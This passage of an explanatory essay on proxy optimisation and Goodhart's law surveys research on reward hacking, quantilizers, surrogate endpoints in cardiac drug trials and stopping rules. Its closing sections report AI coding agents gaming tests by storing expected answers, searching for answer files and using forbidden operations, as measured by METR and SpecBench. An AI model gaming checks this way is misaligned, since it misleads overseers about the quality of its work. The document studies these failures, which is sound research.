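Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but switching to a set of rooms with a higher score never leaves the owner worse off.

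This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Under the same proxy, a robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 on both. Moving from the first to the second raises the proxy and halves the true value. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes all random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. This is because the expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. When two such sums rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other.

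Considering only policies that already score almost as high as possible does not help, and neither does considering only policies with almost no randomness. But if the list of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't a perfect copy of the true ranking.

A hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, because the definition counts every pair of policies, including pairs that training would never compare. A dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if some possible policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for this reason. Their result rules out a guarantee from the proxy alone, so any assurance has to come from limiting which policies the system can reach or how hard it optimises.

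*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more lenient definition, under which reward hacking begins only when the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from. A model just past the peak of the 2022 curves would not be reward hacking, because it still does better than the starting policy, but stopping sooner would have produced a better model.

### The geometry of the turning point

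The same weighted sums explain why the true reward often rises before it falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents each policy as a point whose coordinates give how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy.

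A walker in a fenced field wants to get as far north as possible, but her faulty compass sends her northeast. She makes good progress north until she reaches a fence that runs 20 degrees south of due east. To follow the compass as closely as she can, she turns right along the fence. Every 100 metres she walks now takes her 42 metres further in the compass's direction but 34 metres back south. If the compass were wrong by only 5 degrees, she would turn left instead and follow the fence further north.

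So the first stretch helps whenever the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, and the danger comes with each change of direction. The proxy's rate of improvement also falls at each turn, which gives a rule for stopping. Suppose the walker's compass is wrong by at most θ, and she is moving at an angle φ to the compass direction. In the worst case, she is moving at φ + θ to the direction she wants, so her movement is sure to help only if φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ > sin θ. Since cos φ is her progress by the compass per metre walked, she should stop when it falls below sin θ. If the compass could be wrong by up to 45 degrees, she needs 71 metres of progress per 100 walked. She makes only 42 along the fence, so she stops there. If the error is at most 5 degrees, she needs only 9 and can go on.

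Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states. They varied the distance between proxy and true reward and collected 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the environments and rewards, so it is not an estimate for real AI systems. The experiments do show that an imperfect proxy often causes no decline, even under strong optimisation.

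The stopping rule prevented the decline in every case, but it can lose reward because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even if most of the others would still rise. If the walker with the 45-degree bound really wanted to go east, stopping would lose her 94 metres of progress for every 100 metres she could have walked along the fence. In the experiments, stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, and the loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. If the real angle is larger than θ, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from an expensive but trustworthy source, such as expert judgement.

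### Rare errors and the KL penalty

A developer who doesn't know where the proxy fails can use a KL penalty to penalise the policy for moving away from familiar behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail completely if very large errors are common enough. As before, the score is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

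Suppose the probability that the error exceeds x is 1/x³, so that it exceeds 1,000 in one output in a billion. A policy could produce such outputs 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behave exactly as before. Its average score would rise by at least 10, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.15 nats, because 99 per cent of the behaviour has not changed and the natural logarithm of the ten-million-fold increase in probability is only about 16. With errors above a million, the policy needs such outputs only once in 100,000 for the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. The average score can therefore grow without limit while the divergence goes to zero. If the outputs with these large errors are of ordinary quality, the true value does not change.

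The same method is impractical when errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Producing errors above 1,000 in 1 per cent of outputs would take about 5,000 nats, and even the most efficient way to raise the average error by 10 takes 50 nats.

When the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit, provided that outputs of unlimited value exist. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), where U is the proxy score. Since U is the sum of the true value V and the error X, this factor is the product of e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). The first part favours good outputs exactly as a perfect proxy would, and the second favours good and bad outputs equally because X is independent of V. This argument fails for heavy-tailed errors because e^(X/β)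 then has an infinite average.

"Catastrophic" means that the optimisation achieves nothing, not that it does damage. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may well not find them. To see how likely the problem is, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these texts 1 per cent of the time would have moved about 13 nats for an average gain of 0.026, which is too little for so large a move. But they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and they expect that later sources of reward could have heavier tails.

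The weakest part of the reassuring result is its assumption of independence, because a proxy's errors usually depend on what it is judging. A grader who can reliably assess ordinary essays may be unable to judge one written to manipulate her, and that essay may be worth very little. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice, and that the theorem is false under the obvious weaker assumptions.

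Making a proxy more accurate for the best outputs can make strong optimisation against it give worse results. Suppose an output's score is its true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for the true value and 2 for the error. An output that scores 20 then has an expected true value of 4. Now suppose the error is removed from every output whose true value is above 1 or below −1. One of these outputs can score 20 only if its true value is 20, which is far rarer than a mediocre output having an error of 19 or more. Nearly every output that scores 20 is therefore worth at most 1, and selecting for even higher scores doesn't change this in practice.

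One response is to replace the KL divergence with a stricter measure. *Correlated Proxies* favours the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of new to old probability instead of its logarithm. In the example with errors above 1,000, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000, so a penalty on it would rule the policy out.

### Taylor's quantilizer

A more direct solution is to cap the ratio. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did this with the quantilizer mentioned earlier, which picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the work. If the system keeps the top fraction q, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it was under that distribution, or 100 times for q = 1 per cent.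 This holds however heavy the tails are and however the errors depend on the true value. A quantilizer with q = 1 per cent could not produce the earlier policy with the freak outputs, which had to make those outputs ten million times more likely.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the guarantee as a lower bound on the quantilizer's average true value. The bound is its average score minus k/q, provided that the trusted actions fall short of their scores by k on average and no action's true value exceeds its score. The table applies this bound to trusted actions whose scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with k = 0.02 as in the earlier example.

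| Fraction kept (q) | Average score | Largest expected shortfall (k/q) | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.2 | 1.55 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 0.4 | 1.66 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 20 | −16.63 |

The guarantee rises and then falls, much as the gold score did. Here the best choice is to keep about 5 per cent. The right-hand column gives the worst case, so a developer who knew that the shortfall was much smaller could select more strictly. A developer without that knowledge has no better method of this kind, because Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same cap on harm achieves a higher score.

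The cap reduces performance because it applies to good actions too. If one trusted attempt in a million would solve a problem, a quantilizer with q = 1 per cent will solve it at most once in 10,000 tries. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people already do fairly well and would like done somewhat better. The cap also weakens quickly over a sequence of decisions. A system that picks from the top 10 per cent separately at each of ten steps can make some sequences 10¹⁰ times more likely than they are among trusted attempts, so the guarantee is useful only if the system chooses the whole plan at once. According to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

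The assumption that no action is better than its score also matters. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains what happens without it. If hidden losses have a known limit, either full optimisation or imitation of the trusted actions gives a better guarantee than quantilization. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitation gives any guarantee. The trusted actions can look harmless on average because large gains offset large losses, and selecting among them by score may keep only the losses.

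Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of human play as the trusted distribution. In one, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward, so a reinforcement learning system leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat full optimisation on the true score in all three tasks. In the hopping task, the strictest quantilizer, with q = 1 per cent, also did substantially better than plain imitation, but in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers may have done worse partly because they had to learn the trusted distribution from a limited number of recordings.

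*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to a system whose reward signal is false in some states. The agent visits every state, then randomly picks one whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. If only a small share of states are corrupt in this way, the agent loses little on average compared with an agent that sees the true rewards. An agent that looked for the highest observed reward could end up in a corrupt state every time.

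### Stopping before an unknown breaking point

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Training data are finite and training is imperfect, they say, so no model fully satisfies its objective, and the objective never fully captures what the developers intended. This always leaves a gap between intention and behaviour, and without a mathematical description of that gap, nobody can tell whether it will lead to collapse under strong optimisation. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, because too much optimisation could cause an irreversible loss of control.

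The stopping rules are consistent with this. They use something the developer already knows to stop optimisation before the breaking point, without locating that point. Karwowski's rule requires a bound on the angle between proxy and true reward, and the quantilizer requires a set of actions that rarely do hidden harm. The developer cannot get this knowledge from the proxy's score, so Maier and colleagues are right in this respect.

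Their claim is too strong for tasks where people can check a sample of real results. *Whether or Where?* (2026) gives a stopping rule for best-of-n that uses a calibration curve, which shows how good answers are at each level of the proxy score. Each extra sample shifts the selected answer towards higher scores. If the curve has a single peak, so that quality improves with the score up to some level and then declines, then once an extra sample stops helping, no later one will. A developer can therefore increase n step by step and stop at the first sign of decline. The rule can fail for a mixture of easy and hard questions whose curves peak at different levels, because the combined curve may have several turning points. Developers then need a separate curve for each group.

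*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes another exception. If a reward model gives correct answers lower scores on average but with a wider spread, taking more samples can make results worse at first and then better, because the very highest scores go to correct answers. Stopping at the first decline would then be a mistake. This seems rare. With a cautious threshold, early stopping could still catch 57 per cent of possible cases of reward hacking, and stopping might do harm on only 0.4 per cent of problems.

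Maier and colleagues also treat severe failure as the plausible default under strong optimisation. Most of Karwowski's experiments showed no decline, which counts somewhat against this, but those environments were tiny and contained nothing that could resist correction. A harder problem for their proposal is choosing the limit. Unless people know where the breaking point is, they can only tell that a limit is strict enough if it stays close to what they have already tried and checked. Updating the proxy during training may move the peak further away, but it requires new judgements of the true goal.

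How much optimisation a proxy can safely bear therefore depends partly on how soon people can see real results. A developer whose model solves mathematics problems can compare n = 10, 100 and 1,000 on a few hundred questions with known answers and find the peak in an afternoon. For drugs chosen by a blood test, each point on such a curve would take years to measure.

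## Delay: acting before the real result is known

Delay is the time between an action and the moment people learn its real effect. Mistakes can build up unnoticed during that time. People are also tempted to guide their decisions by another measure that responds sooner, and the outcome then depends on how good that measure is.

### The bottle factory

Wiener's bottle factory runs for maximum productivity, and its owner learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. Wiener gave no other figures, so suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and sells them all until demand drops to 4,000. From then on, 6,000 bottles a day go into storage. An owner who compares output with sales every 30 days will find at most 30 × 6,000 = 180,000 unsold bottles, while one who compares them every 180 days may find 1,080,000. These are the worst cases, in which demand drops just after a check.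 If demand is equally likely to drop on any day, the average surplus is half as large.

Output was a good proxy for profit while the factory could sell everything it made. As with the cobra bounty, the delay affects how much damage the bad proxy causes but doesn't make it a worse proxy.

In general, the harm is at most r × T, where r is the highest rate of harm and T is the longest time it can continue before someone notices and stops it. T is usually longer than the interval between checks. If the accounts take 15 days to prepare and shutting down the line takes 5, a 30-day interval allows 50 days of surplus, or 300,000 bottles. Checking twice as often would only reduce this to 35 days and 210,000 bottles. Speed matters as much as delay, and Wiener worried about differences in time scale because a surplus that grows ten times as fast reaches the same size in a tenth of the time.

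Unsold bottles do mild harm because the owner can sell them later. If he stops production and sells 4,000 a day from stock, he can clear 180,000 bottles in 45 days and 1,080,000 in 270. But if he can only afford to store 300,000, he goes bankrupt on day 50, and a check on day 180 comes too late to prevent it. When harm can't be undone, people need to keep T below L/r, where L is the largest loss they can bear. Here, that limit is 300,000/6,000 = 50 days. If a single action could cause the whole loss at once, no schedule of checks would be frequent enough, and people would have to find the mistake before starting.

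When harm compounds, each day of delay adds more harm than the day before. If 1,000 people have an infection and the number doubles every 30 days, there will be 2,000 cases at a check after 30 days and 64,000 at a check after 180 days, so a delay six times as long leads to 32 times as many cases. In general, harm that starts at H and grows at a constant rate g reaches H·e^(gT) after a delay of T.

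### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

The factory owner could have counted his stock on any day, but in medicine the information people need often doesn't exist yet. A doctor who gives a drug to prevent sudden death after a heart attack can't tell from one living patient whether it has worked, because the patient might have lived without it. Researchers therefore often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

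One such surrogate was the number of premature beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. The review *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes* explains that hospitals began electrical monitoring of the heart in the late 1960s. Doctors thought these beats might lead to lethal rhythms and treated them in hospital patients for two decades without empirical evidence that this helped. The surrogate was convenient because a portable recorder can show how many of the beats a drug has suppressed long before anyone can count the deaths it has prevented.

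The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the assumption. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026), the patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour. They first tried the drugs. If a drug suppressed a patient's premature beats, the researchers randomly assigned that patient to either that drug or a placebo for the main comparison. So the drugs had already succeeded on the surrogate measure before the researchers began comparing deaths.

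Journal Watch (1991) gives the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 treated patients (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but 43 treated patients died of it, compared with 16 on placebo.

The drugs caused 4.8 extra deaths per 100 patients in 10 months, or about 37 extra deaths in the trial. If 100,000 similar patients had taken them for as long, about 4,800 more would have died. A doctor would have had trouble noticing this, because some patients die after heart attacks anyway and a doctor who gives the drugs to every patient has no untreated group for comparison. The trial had an untreated group and a safety board that reviewed the deaths while the trial was running. The board found the extra deaths in April 1989, and the researchers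 stopped both drugs.

Other possible warning signs, such as fainting, new heart attacks and dangerous but non-fatal rhythms, were about equally common in both groups, so a board that had watched only these would have let the trial continue. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the resulting warning against flecainide for patients with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart, but argues that doctors have wrongly extended it to other heart diseases without direct evidence.

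In a smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, the researchers knew how many patients had died but still based their conclusion on the surrogate, arrhythmias. According to *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, a critique of how trials report their results, 9 of 48 patients on lorcainide had died by the sixth week, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. Among the patients still available, severe arrhythmias occurred in 2 of 24 on lorcainide and 13 of 34 on placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic drug and said they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

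The comparison makes the drug look better than it was, because patients who died before week six couldn't be recorded as having an irregular heartbeat then. If deaths also count as failures, most of the apparent advantage disappears, with lorcainide failing in 11 of 33 patients (33 per cent) and the placebo in 14 of 35 (40 per cent).

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when a surrogate can replace the real outcome in a trial. The treatment must affect the surrogate, and the surrogate must be related to the outcome. The most demanding condition is that the surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment. Once we know a patient's surrogate, learning whether they had the treatment should tell us nothing more about their outcome. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, this means that

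P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Invented figures show why correlation is not enough. Suppose that, without treatment, 6 per cent of patients with many premature heartbeats die within a year, compared with 2 per cent of those with few. A drug then reduces the first group's premature heartbeats to only a few.

- If the beats cause the extra deaths and the drug does nothing else, the patients' risk falls from 6 to 2 per cent. This satisfies Prentice's condition.
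- If the beats are only a sign of damaged heart muscle, the muscle is still damaged and the risk stays at 6 per cent. Among patients with few beats, those on the drug die three times as often as the others, so the condition fails.
- If the drug also harms the heart in some other way, the risk might rise to 11 per cent, and the condition fails again.

Untreated patients look the same in all three cases, so a doctor could not learn which case is real by studying them, no matter how many there were. The second case is like the earlier example of restricting wedding ring sales to reduce births. In the actual trial, deaths rose. If the premature beats had been only a sign and the drugs had done nothing except suppress them, deaths would have stayed the same. The drugs must therefore have done harm that the count of premature beats did not reflect, and in their final report the researchers could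 not say how.

Researchers still have to wait for the real outcome the first time, because checking Prentice's criterion requires data on that outcome with and without the treatment. The criterion is also very strict, since it rejects a surrogate that captures 95 per cent of an effect. In practice, statisticians often use a looser test, such as whether effects on the surrogate have predicted effects on the outcome across many past trials.

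A surrogate that works for one treatment may also fail for another. *Effects of Adaptive Servo-Ventilation on Nocturnal Ventricular Arrhythmia in Heart Failure Patients* discusses two treatments for central sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, in people with heart failure. In one trial, a machine that adjusts its air pressure to the patient's breathing was associated with more cardiovascular deaths. In another, a machine that supplies constant pressure suppressed the apnoea but made no difference to mortality. The trials had different patients, so the machines may not explain the whole difference in results. But neither result suggests that correcting the breathing is enough to keep patients alive.

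### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

The heart drugs did harm through something that the surrogate left out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models such omissions mathematically. In the model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could still raise its score by reducing an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes.

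Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and quality. The table adds the assumptions that revenue and quality start at 1 and rise by 1 a month, that diversity and well-being start at 7, and that no value can fall below zero.

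| Month | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.8 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16.0 |
| Final state | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For four months, the designers benefit from using the proxy. By month 6, they have lost everything they gained, even though the proxy has risen the whole time.

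In this example the loss is limited because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when optimizing a fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push total value below any given level. Going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The first condition holds, for example, if the value gained from adding resources to an attribute shrinks towards zero, under some further assumptions about how values and costs add up.

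In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that the condition about directions is too weak, because it doesn't by itself guarantee any loss. In his example, happiness and beauty both start at 2, and the proxy counts only happiness. Optimizing the proxy raises the total from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below zero. He also argues that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail in those cases too.

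Neth proposes a simpler condition. If the proxy omits an attribute that is now above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one, then maximising the proxy will eventually make things worse than they are now. For example, a university department that maximises its number of publications will end up worse off if no number of papers can make up for their insignificance.

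This seems a better account of when proxies fail, but Neth points out that such results only hold in the long run. They do not establish how soon the harm begins, which matters because people would have plenty of time to replace a proxy that took a century to become harmful.

### Updating the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person review the state of the world at regular intervals and keep the proxy, replace it or switch the machine off. These reviews alone guarantee nothing, because the machine might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the next one. In the worst case, the person does best to switch it off at once. They therefore also assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that everything it takes from the omitted attributes goes into the ones it is scored on.

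The person should then choose the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. In the table, an extra unit of resources is at first worth seven times as much in revenue or quality as in diversity or well-being, but by month 4 it is worth the same in all four. Designers who review the system monthly will notice this and stop at a total of 20. If they review it only every three months, they will find in month 3 that revenue and quality are still the best choice and renew the proxy, and by month 6 the total will have fallen back to 16.

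The guarantee of improvement holds if the machine's speed multiplied by the time between reviews is small enough that the ranking of attributes doesn't change before the next review. The surplus in the bottle factory also depended on speed multiplied by the time between checks, so either a slower machine or more frequent checks would have limited it.

The model also assumes that the person can see every attribute at each review and knows its value, and that the machine doesn't hinder the person from changing the proxy. The doctors who prescribed the heart drugs could not see the most important attribute, so they could have replaced their surrogate every week without learning about the extra deaths. Updating the proxy therefore helps when it goes out of date, but not when the real outcome is still unknown.

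An alternative is to make the machine leave all the omitted attributes unchanged. Every gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain. But the machine must then protect things nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard.

### Christiano's argument about measurable goals

Delay also affects which goals people pursue. In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning could shift society towards goals that are easy to measure over short periods. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, see which ones work and use more of those. If they want to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, trial and error doesn't help, because they would need to understand why a particular piece of advice leads to good results.

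A campaign can run 3,650 rounds of tests in ten years if it learns within a day whether a message worked, but only one if the real result takes ten years to appear. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies. He also contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and raising people's reported life satisfaction with helping them live well.

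Christiano expects the quickly measured goals to work as proxies for a while and then diverge from what people want. A police force told to reduce complaints might begin by doing better police work, but end up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. At first people would notice such problems and improve the proxies. As the systems became more complex, correcting them would also come to depend on trial and error aimed at something measurable. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because looking prosperous would be one of the measured goals.

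Several people challenged this in the comments. Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make the problem worse, since people and organisations already optimise for what is easy to measure. He thought a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that machine learning largely consisted of techniques that try many things and do more of what works. He agreed that this was not a necessary feature of AI, and said he was describing what was most likely to go wrong.

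Reward models, which can score an answer in seconds, have since made many more things measurable. This partly supports Baumann, because qualities such as helpfulness can now be measured without a simple formula. But a reward model trained on people's immediate preferences predicts whether someone will like a piece of advice today, and its training data doesn't show whether they will be glad in ten years that they followed it.

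Rohin Shah, another commenter, expected people to solve the problem by default, because they could use better AI systems to improve their reasoning. That would help most where reasoning can replace waiting, for example if an AI pointed out a flaw in a pension plan decades before anyone retired. Carl Shulman similarly thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would quickly use it to build better systems and undo earlier damage. Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, said that what Christiano predicted was already happening and had begun before machine learning. If he is right, Christiano's argument is more plausible as a description of institutions, but it is harder to tell how much damage AI will add.

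People often apply a new tool too widely and then quickly see where it fails, which is some reassurance. The mathematician George Dantzig, for example, used his method for solving optimisation problems to plan his diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next one included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after a few more attempts he gave up on the method. Dantzig could see at a glance that these diets were absurd, but if the method had given him a plausible diet that damaged his heart over thirty years, he would probably have followed it. Christiano's argument is strongest for slow, hidden failures like that, and much weaker for failures that people notice within days.

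### The costs of checking often

If delay is dangerous, it is tempting to check all the time. In the bottle factory this would clearly be wasteful. Suppose a check costs £500, each unsold bottle costs 5p, and demand drops in this way about once in 1,000 days. With T days between checks, the average surplus from a drop is 6,000 × T/2 bottles. The average cost per day in pounds is then

500/T + 0.15T.

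Daily checks cost about £500 a day, monthly checks £21 a day and half-yearly checks £30 a day. The cheapest interval is about 58 days, at just over £17 a day. The best interval shrinks with the square root of the harm, so if each unsold bottle cost a hundred times as much, the owner should check ten times as often. If he would go bankrupt after 50 days of surplus, he should check at least every 50 days, even if the formula gives a longer interval. Checking every 50 days instead of 58 costs only about 20p a day more.

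When reviews are noisy, holding them more often also leads to more good projects being cancelled. Suppose a good project has a 5 per cent chance of looking bad at any one review, the reviews are independent, and a manager cancels a project the first time it looks bad. Over a year, she cancels 5 per cent of good projects if she reviews them once, and 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent, if she reviews them twelve times.

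She can keep the monthly reviews and cancel only after two bad ones in a row, which reduces the share of good projects she cancels in a year to under 3 per cent. But if a bad project looks bad in 80 per cent of reviews, she will now take 2.8 months on average to cancel it, instead of 1.25. Whether this delay is acceptable depends on how much harm a bad project does each month.

Some good projects get worse before they get better. A new product might lose £10,000 a month for a year and then earn £30,000 a month. It is £60,000 down after six months and £120,000 down after twelve, breaks even in month 16, and is £240,000 up after two years. A manager who expects a profit at every review will cancel it. Wiener's standard would avoid this mistake because it compares the result with what people expected at that stage.

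For the first year, the accounts wouldn't help her recognise a product that loses £10,000 a month and never earns anything, because they would look exactly the same for a product that later makes money. She would have to look at something else, such as whether customers who try a prototype want to buy it.

Frequent checks can also give false confidence, as the heart drugs show. More recordings of the patients' heartbeats would have kept suggesting that the drugs were working. Constant monitoring also takes up attention. *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes* cites a hospital where monitors raised more than 854,000 alarms for premature beats in one month, a third of all alarms. The trial's safety board prevented further deaths because it counted deaths, and a yearly count of deaths would have been more useful than hourly heartbeat recordings.

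Additional information isn't harmful in itself. A manager who gets it without spending time or money and weighs it correctly can't expect to do worse, because she can always ignore it. The harm comes from the time and money spent checking, from overreacting to noise, and from the effect on the people whose work she reviews. A team that knows its manager looks at revenue every month has a reason to choose work that pays within the month, and a project that needs two years may never reach its first review.

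## Opacity: passing the final check without doing the task

Even after the final result arrives, people may be unable to tell whether it is any good. A firm that orders a program and receives 50,000 lines of code can run a list of tests on it, but nobody is likely to read all the code, so the program is opaque to the firm.

One reason for opacity is that a final check covers only part of the result. A calculator that passes fifty tests of addition and subtraction may still get 7 × 8 wrong. The check also doesn't show how the system produced the result. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention a program from 2018 that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so this often gave the right answer. The program did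 much worse on unfamiliar scans, as Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for MIRI. A system that reaches a correct answer by faulty reasoning can likewise fail on unfamiliar problems.

The method can matter even when the result is sound. If a builder puts up a good house with stolen bricks, a surveyor who inspects the house will find nothing wrong.

### Gaming, honest error and broken tests

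Bad work can get a high score in two ways. In gaming, the system gets the score without doing the task, for example by storing the expected answers. In honest error, the system attempts the task but makes a mistake that the tests happen to miss. Reward hacking, in the broad sense used so far, covers both. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines cheating on its own tasks more narrowly, as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows.

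The fault can also lie in the check. A broken test may reject correct work, accept anything, or ask for something impossible.

Gaming and honest error need different remedies. Suppose a firm publishes its tests and receives 100 programs, of which 60 are sound, 30 contain honest mistakes and 10 only store the answers to the tests. The tests miss 20 per cent of the programs with honest mistakes, so 60 + 6 + 10 = 76 programs pass, and 16 of these are bad. If the firm publishes more tests of the same kind, it may miss three of the programs with honest mistakes instead of six, but the ten cheating programmers will store the new answers too. Then 73 programs will pass, and 13 of these will be bad. Secret tests would catch the cheats, who could not store the answers in advance.

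It can be hard to tell what has happened. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which models often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored somewhere they could access, and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking, even though there were no stored answers to find. In another task, models used operations that the instructions had forbidden, and METR could not tell whether they were exploiting poor enforcement of the rule or had forgotten the rule.

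### Thirty programs with visible and hidden tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how far visible tests overstate the quality of AI-written software. They work at Weco AI, which makes AIDE, one of the search tools they tested. Their benchmark has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution, to the core of an operating system, with about 110,000.

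For each task, a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and revises code on its own) receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests that each cover one feature. The agent never sees the hidden tests, which combine the features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that the program can join two tables, group the results and filter the groups, while one hidden test requires all three in a single query. The average task has 59 visible and 93 hidden tests. Each task's reference solution passes all of its tests, so every task can be solved.

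The gap is simply

share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Zhao and colleagues did about 2,000 runs in total, using Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. The visible scores were nearly perfect in most settings, but the hidden scores were often far lower. For example, the average gap between Claude Code's visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points with each of the three search tools they tried.

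Large gaps were more common on long tasks. On tasks with under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points, while on tasks with over 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning one program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. The line rises by 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size (28 in their abstract), which adds about 50 points between the parser and the operating system. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some short tasks had features that were hard to combine, and some long ones split easily into separate parts.

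Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

The table shows how different the programs behind these figures can be.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler made of stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Earlier C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database whose features work only separately | 100% | 35% | 65 |
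| C compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |
| Program that fails every test | 0% | 0% | 0 |

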